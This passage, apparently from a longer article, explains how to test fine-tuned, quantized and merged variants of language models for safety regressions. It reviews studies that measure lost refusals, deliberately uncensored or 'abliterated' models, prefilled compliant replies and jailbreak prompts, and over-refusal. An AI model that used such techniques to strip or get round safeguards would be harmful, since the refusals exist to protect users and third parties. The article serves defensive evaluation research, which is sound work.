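# Testing for Safety Regressions in Fine-Tuned, Quantized and Merged Versions of a Language Model

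## What is a variant of a model, and what is a safety regression?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set by training. Some developers, including Alibaba, Google, IBM and Meta, publish their models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can change them. A variant is a model made by changing the weights of another model, called its parent. Developers usually train a chat model to refuse dangerous requests before they release it. This safety training acts on the same weights as any later change, so a variant can be less safe than its parent, sometimes without its maker noticing. A safety regression is a real worsening of a stated safety behaviour in a variant relative to its parent, under the same test conditions.

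Developers train chat models in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The resulting pretrained model (or base model) continues whatever text it is given. Given "How do I pick a lock?", it may answer, or it may add five more questions, as a page from a web forum might. In the second stage, instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good replies, and often on ratings of its own replies, until it reliably does what users ask. Safety training is usually part of this second stage and pairs harmful requests with refusals. Developers often publish both the base model and the chat model. For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-8B-Base, which is only pretrained, alongside the chat model Qwen3-8B.

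### Three ways to make a variant

Fine-tuning is further training on new data. A firm that sells booking software to dentists might train a chat model on ten thousand of its appointment dialogues, and the resulting model is called a fine-tune. The firm can adjust every weight, or it can leave the parent model's weights unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. LoRA, the best-known kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix.

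Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, which allows 65,536 distinct values. Four bits allow only 16, so a simple quantization tool rounds each weight to one of 16 levels, and small groups of weights share a scaling factor to reduce the rounding error. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, with 27 billion weights, needs 56 GB at 16 bits and 16 to 19 GB at 4 bits, according to *Qwen3.8*, a guide from Unsloth, a firm that publishes quantized models. The 4-bit version can run on a gaming graphics card. A quantized build is a copy made with a particular tool in a particular format, and two 4-bit builds of the same parent may behave differently.

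Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic, usually with no training at all. Somebody who has one fine-tune that is good at Japanese and another that is good at mathematics might merge them in the hope of getting both skills. One common recipe, task arithmetic, starts from the base model that the two have in common and adds up what each fine-tune changed. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, their report on a tool that infers a model's ancestry from its weights, write it as

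W = B + Σ λᵢ (Wᵢ − B)

where B is a matrix of weights in the base, Wᵢ is the matching matrix in the i-th fine-tune, and λᵢ sets how much of that fine-tune's change to keep. If one particular weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.54 in the first fine-tune and 0.47 in the second, and both λ are 1, the merge gets 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.51.

A variant can itself be modified to make further variants. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. In one example, the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 held 147 models over five generations. IBM's model had 18 direct children, 5 of them fine-tunes and 13 quantized builds. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had children, so the other 128 models in the tree descend from those two. If either fine-tune had lost a safeguard, every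 model descended from it would have started from the weakened copy.

The weights are little help in spotting such a loss, so testers have to look at the variant's replies. Bin Adil and Aamir compare models by cosine similarity, a measure on which identical weights score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. A 4-bit version of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The measure identifies related models very well, but the fine-tunes that people merge also score 0.99 or more against each other, even though they differ in what they can do and possibly in what they refuse.

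### How many variants there are

Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer survey, reports that the total grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of the year, or by roughly 2,500 new repositories a day. The total had passed 3 million by 1 December, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), which covers the autumn survey. These totals include image and speech models, and original models as well as variants.

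Alibaba's Qwen models have the most variants. Constellation Research quotes the summer survey's count of 151,448, growing by 180 to 210 a day. 凤凰网 gives more than 170,000 for the autumn, which fits that pace. Fortune's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports Alibaba's own figure for August, which is much higher at over 300,000. A count that depends on makers naming their parent model will be too low, which may explain part of the gap.

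A single model has fewer variants, but still far more than anyone could test by hand. Hugging Face lists 1,966 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B. This count is rough, since it includes a quantized build, in 4-bit and 6-bit formats, from the software project hipfire. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) linked 17,500 models to Mistral-7B, but had scores for only 300 of them on TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

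Documentation is often missing too, though the 2025 studies disagree on how often. Horwitz and colleagues found that over half of all models (over 60% elsewhere in the paper) lacked a model card, the page describing the model, and that fewer than 30% named a parent. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67% of models. The two teams may have differed on whether to count automatically generated stubs as cards. Laufer and colleagues also found that cards are shorter and use more templates and generated text in later generations of a model family, so what the first developer wrote about safety may well be missing by the third generation.

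Most of these models have hardly any users. Hugging Face's summer survey, as reported by 华尔街见闻, found that 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. The number of models therefore overstates how widely they are used. But the popular 1.5% also include modified versions of other models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who quantize, fine-tune and repackage other people's models. In its data for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, lmstudio-community, an account that mainly offers quantized builds of other developers' models, had the most downloads, with 16.4% of the total. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was second with 9.6%.

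Making a variant no longer takes much skill. Qwen's page for its model Qwen4-35B-A3B offers prompts that visitors can paste into a coding agent. With one, the agent fine-tunes the model on the visitor's data and uploads the result. With another, it makes a 4-bit copy, uploads it and reports how much memory the copy needs. Neither prompt includes a safety test, although with a separate prompt the agent will run any benchmark the visitor names. Agents already do a good deal of the uploading. 凤凰网 reports that they created about one in seven new repositories of all kinds in September 2026.

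### Regression testing, in software and in models

Programmers catch accidental damage by keeping a suite of tests, each pairing an input with the output the program should give, and rerunning the suite after every change. If a payroll program calculated a pension deduction as 212.40 yesterday and calculates it as 212.39 today, a test fails, and the programmer knows that the latest change broke something that used to work. Programmers call such a fault a regression, and they call this routine regression testing. It seems natural to test models the same way, by sending the same requests to the parent and the variant and seeing what got worse.

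The software idea of a regression applies only partly to language models. A model normally picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. Turning off the randomness reduces this variation but doesn't eliminate it, because a change in hardware, or in how many requests a server handles at once, can alter the rounding and change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. A single changed answer is therefore only weak evidence of a regression in a model, though it would be enough to establish one in payroll software.

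There is also no correct output to check against, so a judge has to classify each reply. The judge can be a person, a rule (such as a search for the phrase "I can't help with that") or another language model. Harmful compliance means that the reply gives the user substantially what they asked for in a harmful request. A refusal is a reply that declines the request. Many replies are neither, such as gibberish from a badly quantized build, so a fall in refusals does not by itself mean that harmful compliance has risen. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Testers need to count it as well, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests but be useless.

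A payroll test suite can include every tax band, but no safety test can include every harmful request in every wording and language, so a safety test uses a sample and its result is a rate. The usual one is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attacks that count as successful under a stated judge, attack and number of attempts. If 14 of 200 requests succeed, the ASR is 7%. A stricter judge or a second attempt at each request could change that figure even if the model stayed the same. Reusing a public sample also risks contamination, meaning that the test prompts, or close copies of them, may have been used to train or select the model under test.

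Suppose a tester sends the same 500 harmful requests to a parent and a variant. The parent complies with 20 and the variant with 24. The shift, which is the difference between the two compliance rates, is 0.8 percentage points. More than four responses may have changed, though. If the variant refuses 9 of the requests that the parent answered and answers 13 that the parent refused, the churn is 22 out of 500, or 4.4%. Churn is the share of prompts whose label (complied or refused) differs in either direction.

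Whether any of this is a regression depends on how much labels change by chance. A tester can estimate this by running the same test on a null variant, a copy changed so slightly that its safety should be the same. If the null variant shows a similar shift, the extra four replies are not evidence of a regression. The tester also needs to set a margin, the largest worsening they will tolerate, before seeing the results. Otherwise, they could too easily decide afterwards that 0.8 points was acceptable.

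### Which parent to compare with

Suppose two fine-tuned models each comply with 60% of a set of harmful requests. One was made from a chat model that complied with 5%, so it has regressed by 55 percentage points. The other was made from a pretrained model that never had any safety training, so it had no refusals to lose. It is no safer than the first, and a school choosing a tutor for its pupils should care about the 60% whichever model the tutor was made from.

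Comparing a fine-tune with its pretrained parent can mislead even when both are tested. A pretrained model may respond to a harmful question by rambling or adding more questions, which a judge will mark as harmless, so its ASR can be low simply because it is bad at answering. Fine-tuning on innocent dialogues teaches it to answer, and the ASR goes up. The danger may be real, but it comes from the model's improved ability to follow instructions rather than from a lost safeguard. The maker of such a fine-tune might do better to compare it with the developer's own chat model built on the same base. That comparison is useful to someone choosing between the two, but it should not be presented as a regression test.

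Small regressions can add up when variants are built from other variants. If four makers in a row each accept a model two points worse than its parent, every model passes its maker's test, but the last can be eight points worse than the original chat model. A tester will catch this by comparing the last variant with the original chat model as well as with its immediate parent, which takes one more run. A merge has several parents, which may not be equally safe, so its tester has to state which one is the reference.

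Some people remove a model's safeguards on purpose. They train or edit the model until it stops refusing, and often advertise the result as "uncensored". A test on such a model will show a large regression, as expected, though the result may still be useful to someone who is about to merge that model into another. Regression testing is chiefly for developers who would want to know about a regression and have no other way of finding out, such as the dental software firm. It picked a chat model with safety training, trained it on harmless dialogues and checked that it handled appointments correctly. That check would not show whether the model now helps a caller forge a prescription.

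## How much does fine-tuning change a model's safety?

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday requests with helpful answers. The data wasn't designed to weaken safeguards, but both models gave more harmful replies afterwards. Another team then found the same in Llama-2-7b-Chat after training it on school maths problems. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues recount in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) that the two teams got different results from longer training. Qi's team saw safety improve slightly between one epoch (one pass through the training data) and five, while the other team saw it get worse. Because training is expensive, researchers usually ran each experiment once, so it was hard to know how much a second run would have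 differed.

### One recipe, five seeds

Fraser and colleagues at the National Research Council of Canada measured that variation in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained separate LoRA adapters for each model on Dolly and on a sample of Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 question-and-answer pairs, with all safety-related questions left out. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Each run lasted five epochs, and they tested the copy saved after each epoch.

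Their test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories that range from death threats to unqualified medical advice. A judge model decided whether each reply fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score was the share of requests fulfilled. Every recipe raised the score substantially above the starting model's. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

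Some of that nine-point gap may come from random sampling rather than training. The team seems to have measured it at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens), and when they tested a single fine-tune five times at that setting, its score also varied. On 440 requests, randomness in the replies alone would spread five scores by less than five points on average. The training seed therefore probably explains part of the gap, although luck always contributes to the widest gap among many comparisons. Either way, comparing two training recipes requires several runs of each.

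The team also tested whether the damage came from the new content or from training itself. They had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. The scores were much lower, meaning safer, than with the original answers. On its own Dolly answers, the model was slightly safer after one epoch and finished training only slightly less safe than it started. Fraser and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from the novelty of the data rather than from the adapter or the 4-bit format used in training.

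However, the starting models may not have had any safety training to lose. The paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to pretrained checkpoints. According to one of the linked pages, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the company made its chat models by putting the pretrained model through several rounds of alignment training. Mistral AI warns in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* that even the Instruct version has no moderation mechanisms.

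If the team used the linked models, the higher scores don't show that fine-tuning removed a safeguard, because training on Dolly and Alpaca may only have taught a rambling pretrained model to answer. The experiment with the model's own answers fits this explanation equally well, since training on its own rambling wouldn't teach it to answer anything, harmful or not. The result on seeds still holds because it compares fine-tunes with each other, though the spread might be different in a model that firmly refused harmful requests before fine-tuning.

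OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, the only model in the study that was certainly a chat model, became safer after fine-tuning on the same data. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adds its own safeguards, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of fine-tuning itself.

### Fine-tunes of chat models

A year later, members of the same group ran a larger experiment that clearly started from chat models. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for four chat models on tasks with checkable answers. For each model and task, they selected the copy that was most accurate at the task, much as a developer would before publishing. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, then checked each selected copy's replies to 1,840 unsafe questions, and the table shows the percentage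 it judged harmful.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent (chat model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| Fine-tuned on school maths | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Fine-tuned on science questions | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |

Four of the eight fine-tunes were less safe than their parents, by less than two points each, and the other four were safer. Qwen3-4B, which started out far less safe than the others, improved a lot. Harm generally rose during the first two epochs and then fell, so a developer who stops training early may publish a less safe model than one who continues. On two further tasks with one-word answers, some fine-tunes replied to harmful questions with a single letter, which the classifier often misjudged as harmful.

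Whether fine-tuning raised or lowered a model's harmfulness rate could depend on the test questions. A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on maths had a much lower harmfulness rate than its parent on SORRY-Bench but a higher one on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 requests chosen because they are clearly harmful.

Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) cover more training methods in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. They fine-tuned four chat models of 7 to 8 billion weights on ordinary conversations and sent each resulting model the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, another public test. Across 235 fine-tuned models, the share of safe replies fell by an average of 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The average excludes 29 of the 264 models they trained, which crashed or could no longer hold a decent conversation.

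The average change was small, but the models differed widely. Google's Gemma was the only one of the four to become significantly less safe on average, while Qwen became slightly safer. Mistral, whose chat model gave safe replies to only 55% of the requests before fine-tuning, changed the most in both directions. The training method also mattered. LoRA and IA³, an adapter that rescales some of a model's internal signals, tended to preserve or improve safety. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which learn an artificial addition to the prompt without changing the model's weights, tended to reduce it. The subject of the training data mattered less. In a follow-up, Taraghi and colleagues found no significant difference in safety between models trained on conversations and models trained on coding exercises.

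An average over all harmful requests can also hide a drop in safety in one category. In the conversation experiment, safety fell significantly for requests about child abuse, fraud, adult content and privacy violations, but rose for requests about malware.

### Fine-tunes that people have published

Researchers choose clean data and sensible settings, but the makers of public models may not. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that others had uploaded to Hugging Face. They began with four popular small models and about 2,700 variants tagged as derived from them. A keyword filter cut the variants to about 1,300, and a language model scored each remaining model card on whether it documented the task, training method, data and safety. Han and Takahashi read the best-documented cards themselves and picked a varied set, including some models deliberately made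 unsafe. Their main results cover two families, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B.

They used 15 public benchmarks and a majority vote of three judge models to score every model on four axes: safety (harmful requests in general), cyber misuse (help with attacks on computers), general ability (knowledge and reasoning), and over-refusal. The table shows how many points out of 100 each model lost relative to its family's chat model, so a negative number is an improvement.

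| Model | Safety | Cyber misuse | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B (pretrained) | 17.5 | 34.5 | −3.5 | 13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | 14.2 | 29.9 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | 5.7 | −4.3 | 1.7 | 12.0 |
| code-instruct | 3.1 | 2.1 | −12.6 | 12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | 2.0 | −16.2 | −10.3 | 9.9 |
| Abliterated | 1.9 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
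| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | −6.2 | −11.6 | 0.5 | 5.4 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | 13.5 | 15.8 | 9.0 | 16.9 |
| hh_harmful | 2.7 | −2.9 | 18.6 | 5.9 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | −0.5 | 4.3 | 23.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | −18.5 | −8.2 | 29.7 | 0.6 |

Han and Takahashi report a mean safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family. That mean includes the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which was not made from the chat model. Without it, the mean safety loss for the other seven models is 3.1 points, and the mean loss on cyber misuse falls from 4.8 points to 0.6. Most of the remaining safety loss comes from Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose four scores are close to those of the pretrained model. It may have been made from that model rather than the chat model. The other six lost an average of 1.25 points on safety, and one of them, Vikhr-Instruct, became safer on both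 harmful axes.

In the Qwen family, the mean safety score barely changed, and the damage was mainly over-refusal, which worsened by 20.1 points on average. The extreme case, Qwen3-1.7B-FC, scored 18.5 points better than its parent on harmful requests and 29.7 points worse on harmless ones, with almost no loss of general ability. A tester who sent it only harmful requests would have seen a large improvement and missed the over-refusal.

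Model names and model cards were poor guides to these scores. "Abliterated" usually means that a model has been edited to stop it refusing, yet the model of that name lost only 1.9 points on safety. The audit covered eleven fine-tunes, chosen partly for good documentation, so it can't establish how common regressions are on Hugging Face, but they varied widely among models with the same parent. A small weight patch that Han and Takahashi built from the chat model raised the Llama family's mean safety score by about 8.5 points.

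### Models trained to reason

Some developers fine-tune a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This made models less safe in most of the comparisons in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), although the reasoning gives a model more chance to recognize a harmful request. VibeThinker-3B, for example, is a reasoning model made from Qwen2.5-3B. On 200 harmful requests, with eight replies to each, a judge marked 15.4% of VibeThinker's complete replies as harmful, against 10.5% for its parent.

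Comparing a reasoning fine-tune with a parent that answers immediately may measure the effect of reasoning aloud as well as the effect of the new training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models let the user turn reasoning on or off without changing the weights. When Latif and colleagues turned it on, the share of harmful final answers rose at all four sizes they tested. It rose from 31.7% to 40.8% in the model with 1.7 billion weights, and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the one with 8 billion, where the difference was just short of statistical significance.

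OLMo 3 is an open model whose developers published copies from every stage of training. From one pretrained model they made a branch called Instruct and a reasoning branch called Think. On SORRY-Bench, the pretrained model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of requests, the finished Instruct model to 3.9% and the finished Think model to 7.6%. Think's rate is about a fifth of the pretrained model's but nearly twice Instruct's, so how safe it looks depends on which model it is compared with. Latif and colleagues warn that the branches also differ in their training data and objectives, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference between them.

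A developer's own later training can undo some of its safety work. In the Instruct branch, the rate on AILuminate, another safety benchmark, rose from 4.8% after the first stage of instruction tuning to 9.8% in the finished model.

### Models that people uncensor on purpose

The changes are far larger when the maker is trying to remove the safeguards. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for text models with words such as "uncensored" in their names, tags or cards, and counted 8,608 repositories up to 9 September 2025. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, slightly more than the popular chat model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone had at the time.

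The number of distinct models must be lower, because repackaged copies count separately. One account, mradermacher, which specialises in converting other people's models, hosted 1,593 of the repositories. The search terms also included "roleplay", which will have caught some models that nobody had uncensored. But the search missed any model whose maker didn't advertise the change.

Sokhansanj then sent 50 unsafe prompts to 20 of these uncensored models and to 5 unmodified ones. On average, the uncensored models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The study did not compare each uncensored model with the model it was made from, so the gap of about 61 points is only a rough estimate of the effect of uncensoring. One of the five unmodified models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, was itself a fine-tune. DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model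 on text from DeepSeek's own reasoning model. It complied with 39% of the prompts, more than twice the rate of any other unmodified model.

### Why harmless data can do harm

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists the main explanations researchers have proposed for why fine-tuning can weaken safety. One is that safety training is shallow and mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. An opening such as "I can't" or "Sure" usually determines whether the model goes on to refuse or help, and fine-tuning on helpful answers trains it to start helping straight away. Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small share of the weights, which later training can disturb by accident. A third, called elasticity, is that models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour when trained further, because pretraining used far more data than safety training.

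Some other researchers blame similarity between the new training data and the data the developer used for safety training. According to Fraser and colleagues, Luxi He and colleagues reported in 2024 that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats did the most damage. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

A more specific idea is that learning a training example weakens refusals if the example's gradient conflicts with the direction of weight change that would strengthen them. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights to make the model better at that example. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tests this idea by fine-tuning models on the 100 harmless examples with the least conflict. In the main comparison, these examples did less damage than 100 random ones, as expected. But the attack success rate on HEx-PHI still exceeded 52% for every version of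 safety training tested. Conflict appears to increase the damage but not to be necessary for it.

That figure is also hard to reconcile with the small average loss that Taraghi and colleagues found on the same benchmark. The training methods may partly explain the difference, since the 100-example experiments updated every weight, whereas Taraghi and colleagues trained only small add-ons.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of how damage could occur even with no conflict at the start. Let g be the gradient of the new task, and let s be a direction in which changes to the weights reduce safety. If the two are at right angles, s·g = 0, and the first training step, −ηg, leaves safety alone (η is the step size). But the gradient changes as the weights move. After one step it is roughly g − ηHg, where H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the task's error. After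 two steps the weights have moved by about

−2ηg + η²Hg

and the part of this movement along s is η² s·Hg, which need not be zero. Curvature can therefore steer training into safety-sensitive directions that the first step avoided. This mechanism is mathematically sound, but the argument alone doesn't settle how much of the damage in real fine-tunes it accounts for.

Han and Takahashi tested a simpler geometric idea in their audit. Earlier research found that a chat model's refusals depend heavily on one direction in its internal activity, so fine-tuning might do its damage by rotating that direction. They measured the rotation in each public fine-tune and found only a weak link with the model's overall losses across the four axes. Sushi-Coder lost 13.5 points on safety, although its refusal direction had hardly moved.

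The explanations also don't easily account for fine-tunes that become safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harm peaked early in training and then declined while the models kept getting better at their tasks. If safety simply wore away as the weights drifted, longer training should have made the models less safe. The researchers write that the reasons for the recovery are not yet clear.

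## What does quantization do to refusals?

Quantization rounds a model's weights to save memory. This changes nearly every weight, including the ones that safety training adjusted, so it could change the model's refusals, though people who only want the same model in less memory have little reason to expect that. Researchers who have tested quantized models disagree about whether they refuse less, more or about as often as the originals.

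### How the formats round

Suppose a group of weights runs from −0.30 to 0.45. A 4-bit tool that spaces its 16 levels evenly puts them 0.05 apart, at −0.30, −0.25 and so on up to 0.45. A weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10, an error of −0.02. With 8 bits the levels would be about 0.003 apart, and no weight in the group would move by more than 0.0015.

One large weight makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the group also contained a weight of 1.20, the 16 levels would be 0.10 apart, and a weight of 0.16 would become 0.20 instead of 0.15. Tools therefore use small groups, often of 32 or 64 weights. Each group also stores its scale and starting point, which typically take 32 bits together. That adds half a bit per weight in groups of 64, so a "4-bit" build uses 4.5 bits per weight.

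Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, rounds each weight separately. GPTQ and AWQ instead run sample text (calibration data) through the model and use the results to keep each layer's output close to the original. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for the errors so far. For example, two weights of 0.12 whose inputs are usually equal should together contribute 0.24 times the input, but rounding both to 0.10 gives 0.20. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.10, raises the second to 0.14, and rounds that to 0.15, for a total of 0.25.

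Before rounding, AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest inputs, which reduces their rounding error. If weights round to the nearest 0.05, a weight of 0.12 normally becomes 0.10, an error of 0.02. If AWQ doubles the weight first, it becomes 0.24 and rounds to 0.25. The model then halves the matching input, so the weight acts like 0.125 and the error is 0.005.

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. Its quantization formats range from Q8_0 (8 bits per weight) down to Q2_K (nominally 2). The popular Q4_K_M format stores most weights at 4 bits and gives more bits to some of the most important matrices, for an average of about 5 bits per weight. Whoever quantizes a model this way can supply calibration data but doesn't have to.

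These quantization methods are all designed to stay close to the original model's weights or to its outputs on ordinary text. None of them includes a test of whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

### Good quality, fewer refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a quantized model that keeps its quality also keeps its safety. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format, including the unquantized or least quantized baselines. The six models have 1 to 7 billion weights, and the formats are GGUF at several quantization levels, AWQ and GPTQ. The main quality measure, BERTScore, uses a language model to rate how closely a reply resembles a reference answer.

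In nine builds, quality fell by less than two points or rose, while the refusal rate on harmful prompts dropped by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, out of 11 builds that did. The table shows these nine and a borderline case, Mistral-7B in Q2_K, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Quality (BERTScore) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
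| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Within each model, Kadadekar also calculated how each quality measure correlated with each safety measure across the builds. For all 36 pairings, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore, for example, rose with refusals in three models and fell with them in the other three. So no quality measure worked as a guide to safety across all six models. However, the sign changes could be due to chance rather than a real reversal between models. Each correlation rests on fewer than ten builds, and if quality and safety were unrelated,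 a given pairing would have the same sign in all six models only about once in 32 times.

The largest drops in refusals are too big to be due to chance. Every change in the table is a multiple of 1/220, which suggests that each rate is based on about 220 prompts. With that many prompts, two independent rates near 50% could differ by up to about nine points by chance, and by less when both models get the same prompts. The drops of 11 to 14 points are less certain. The rates also seem to come from a keyword rule, since Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3*, apparently from the same project, defines refusal that way. A judge model found smaller maximum changes in the AWQ, GPTQ and Q3_K_S builds.

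The choice of baseline is a bigger problem, because the AWQ and GPTQ builds were probably compared with a parent model running in different software. Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds in llama.cpp through Ollama, the AWQ builds in AutoAWQ and the GPTQ builds in AutoGPTQ. Given the number of builds, the baselines can only have been GGUF. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142* also lists the AWQ and GPTQ results as separate runs that the project combined with "legacy" data.

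The software used to run a model can change the prompt the model receives. Ollama normally wraps each request in the model's chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends. With the other two libraries, the tester usually has to add the template. Without it, a chat model may treat the request as text to continue and refuse less often.

Several details in the table fit this explanation. Rounding discards information, so it is unlikely to make a small model eight points better. But a change in the length or layout of replies could bring them closer to the reference answers, and Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3* calls the Llama scores "inflated" and describes the effect as a distortion rather than a gain. The AWQ and GPTQ builds of each Llama and Mistral model also changed by almost the same amount, although the two methods round differently. Phi-2 is a pretrained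 model, yet its baseline must have refused at least 55% of the prompts, and a template that presents the model as an assistant may have caused this.

None of this proves that the prompts differed. Running the 16-bit parents in AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ would test whether they did. If the template, rather than the rounded weights, turned out to be the cause, users who ran the builds the same way would still get fewer refusals.

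The GGUF builds ran in the same software as their baselines, so those comparisons are more reliable. From Q8_0 down to Q4_K_M, no build's refusal rate, as scored by the judge model, changed by more than 2.7 percentage points. But one of the six Q4_K_M builds failed Kadadekar's wider set of safety checks, as did three of the six Q2_K builds.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared each quantized build with a 16-bit original running in the same software. The study tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights, mainly in MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips. The standard 4-bit build used round-to-nearest quantization with groups of 64 weights.

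Kaya gave the model 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply already supplied, and measured how often it continued into harmful content. Kaya also gave it 400 jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around refusals, with no part of the reply supplied.

When the start of the reply was supplied, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 4 bits, a shift of +6.2 points (95% interval 2.8 to 9.8). Llama-3.2-3B's rate of compliance with the jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% at 16 bits to 34.8% at 4 bits, a shift of −10.3 points (95% interval −14.0 to −6.2). Qwen2.5-3B didn't shift significantly on the jailbreak prompts, nor did Llama-3.2-3B when the start was supplied. Qwen3-4B didn't shift significantly in either situation. The matching 8-bit builds showed no significant shift.

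Llama's 4-bit build also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, but it refused plain harmless requests about as often as before, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Han and Takahashi's audit found a larger version of the same pattern in the fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B-FC.

### Is it the rounding, or any change of that size?

Refusals might be so fragile that any change to a given model's weights as large as 4-bit rounding would shift its refusals in the same direction. Kaya tested this by changing the weights by the same amount in other patterns.

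Let E be the rounding error in each weight. In the earlier example, a weight of 0.12 became 0.10, so E was −0.02. Kaya built a mirror-image model by subtracting E from each original weight, which would turn 0.12 into 0.14. Other models had half the error (0.11) or double (0.08). Kaya made three more by shuffling the errors among the weights in each group, and another three by replacing the errors with random noise of the same overall size. The table shows the change in the percentage of harmful or compliant replies, relative to the 16-bit original.

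| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, start supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Actual 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Double the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Errors shuffled (three builds) | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
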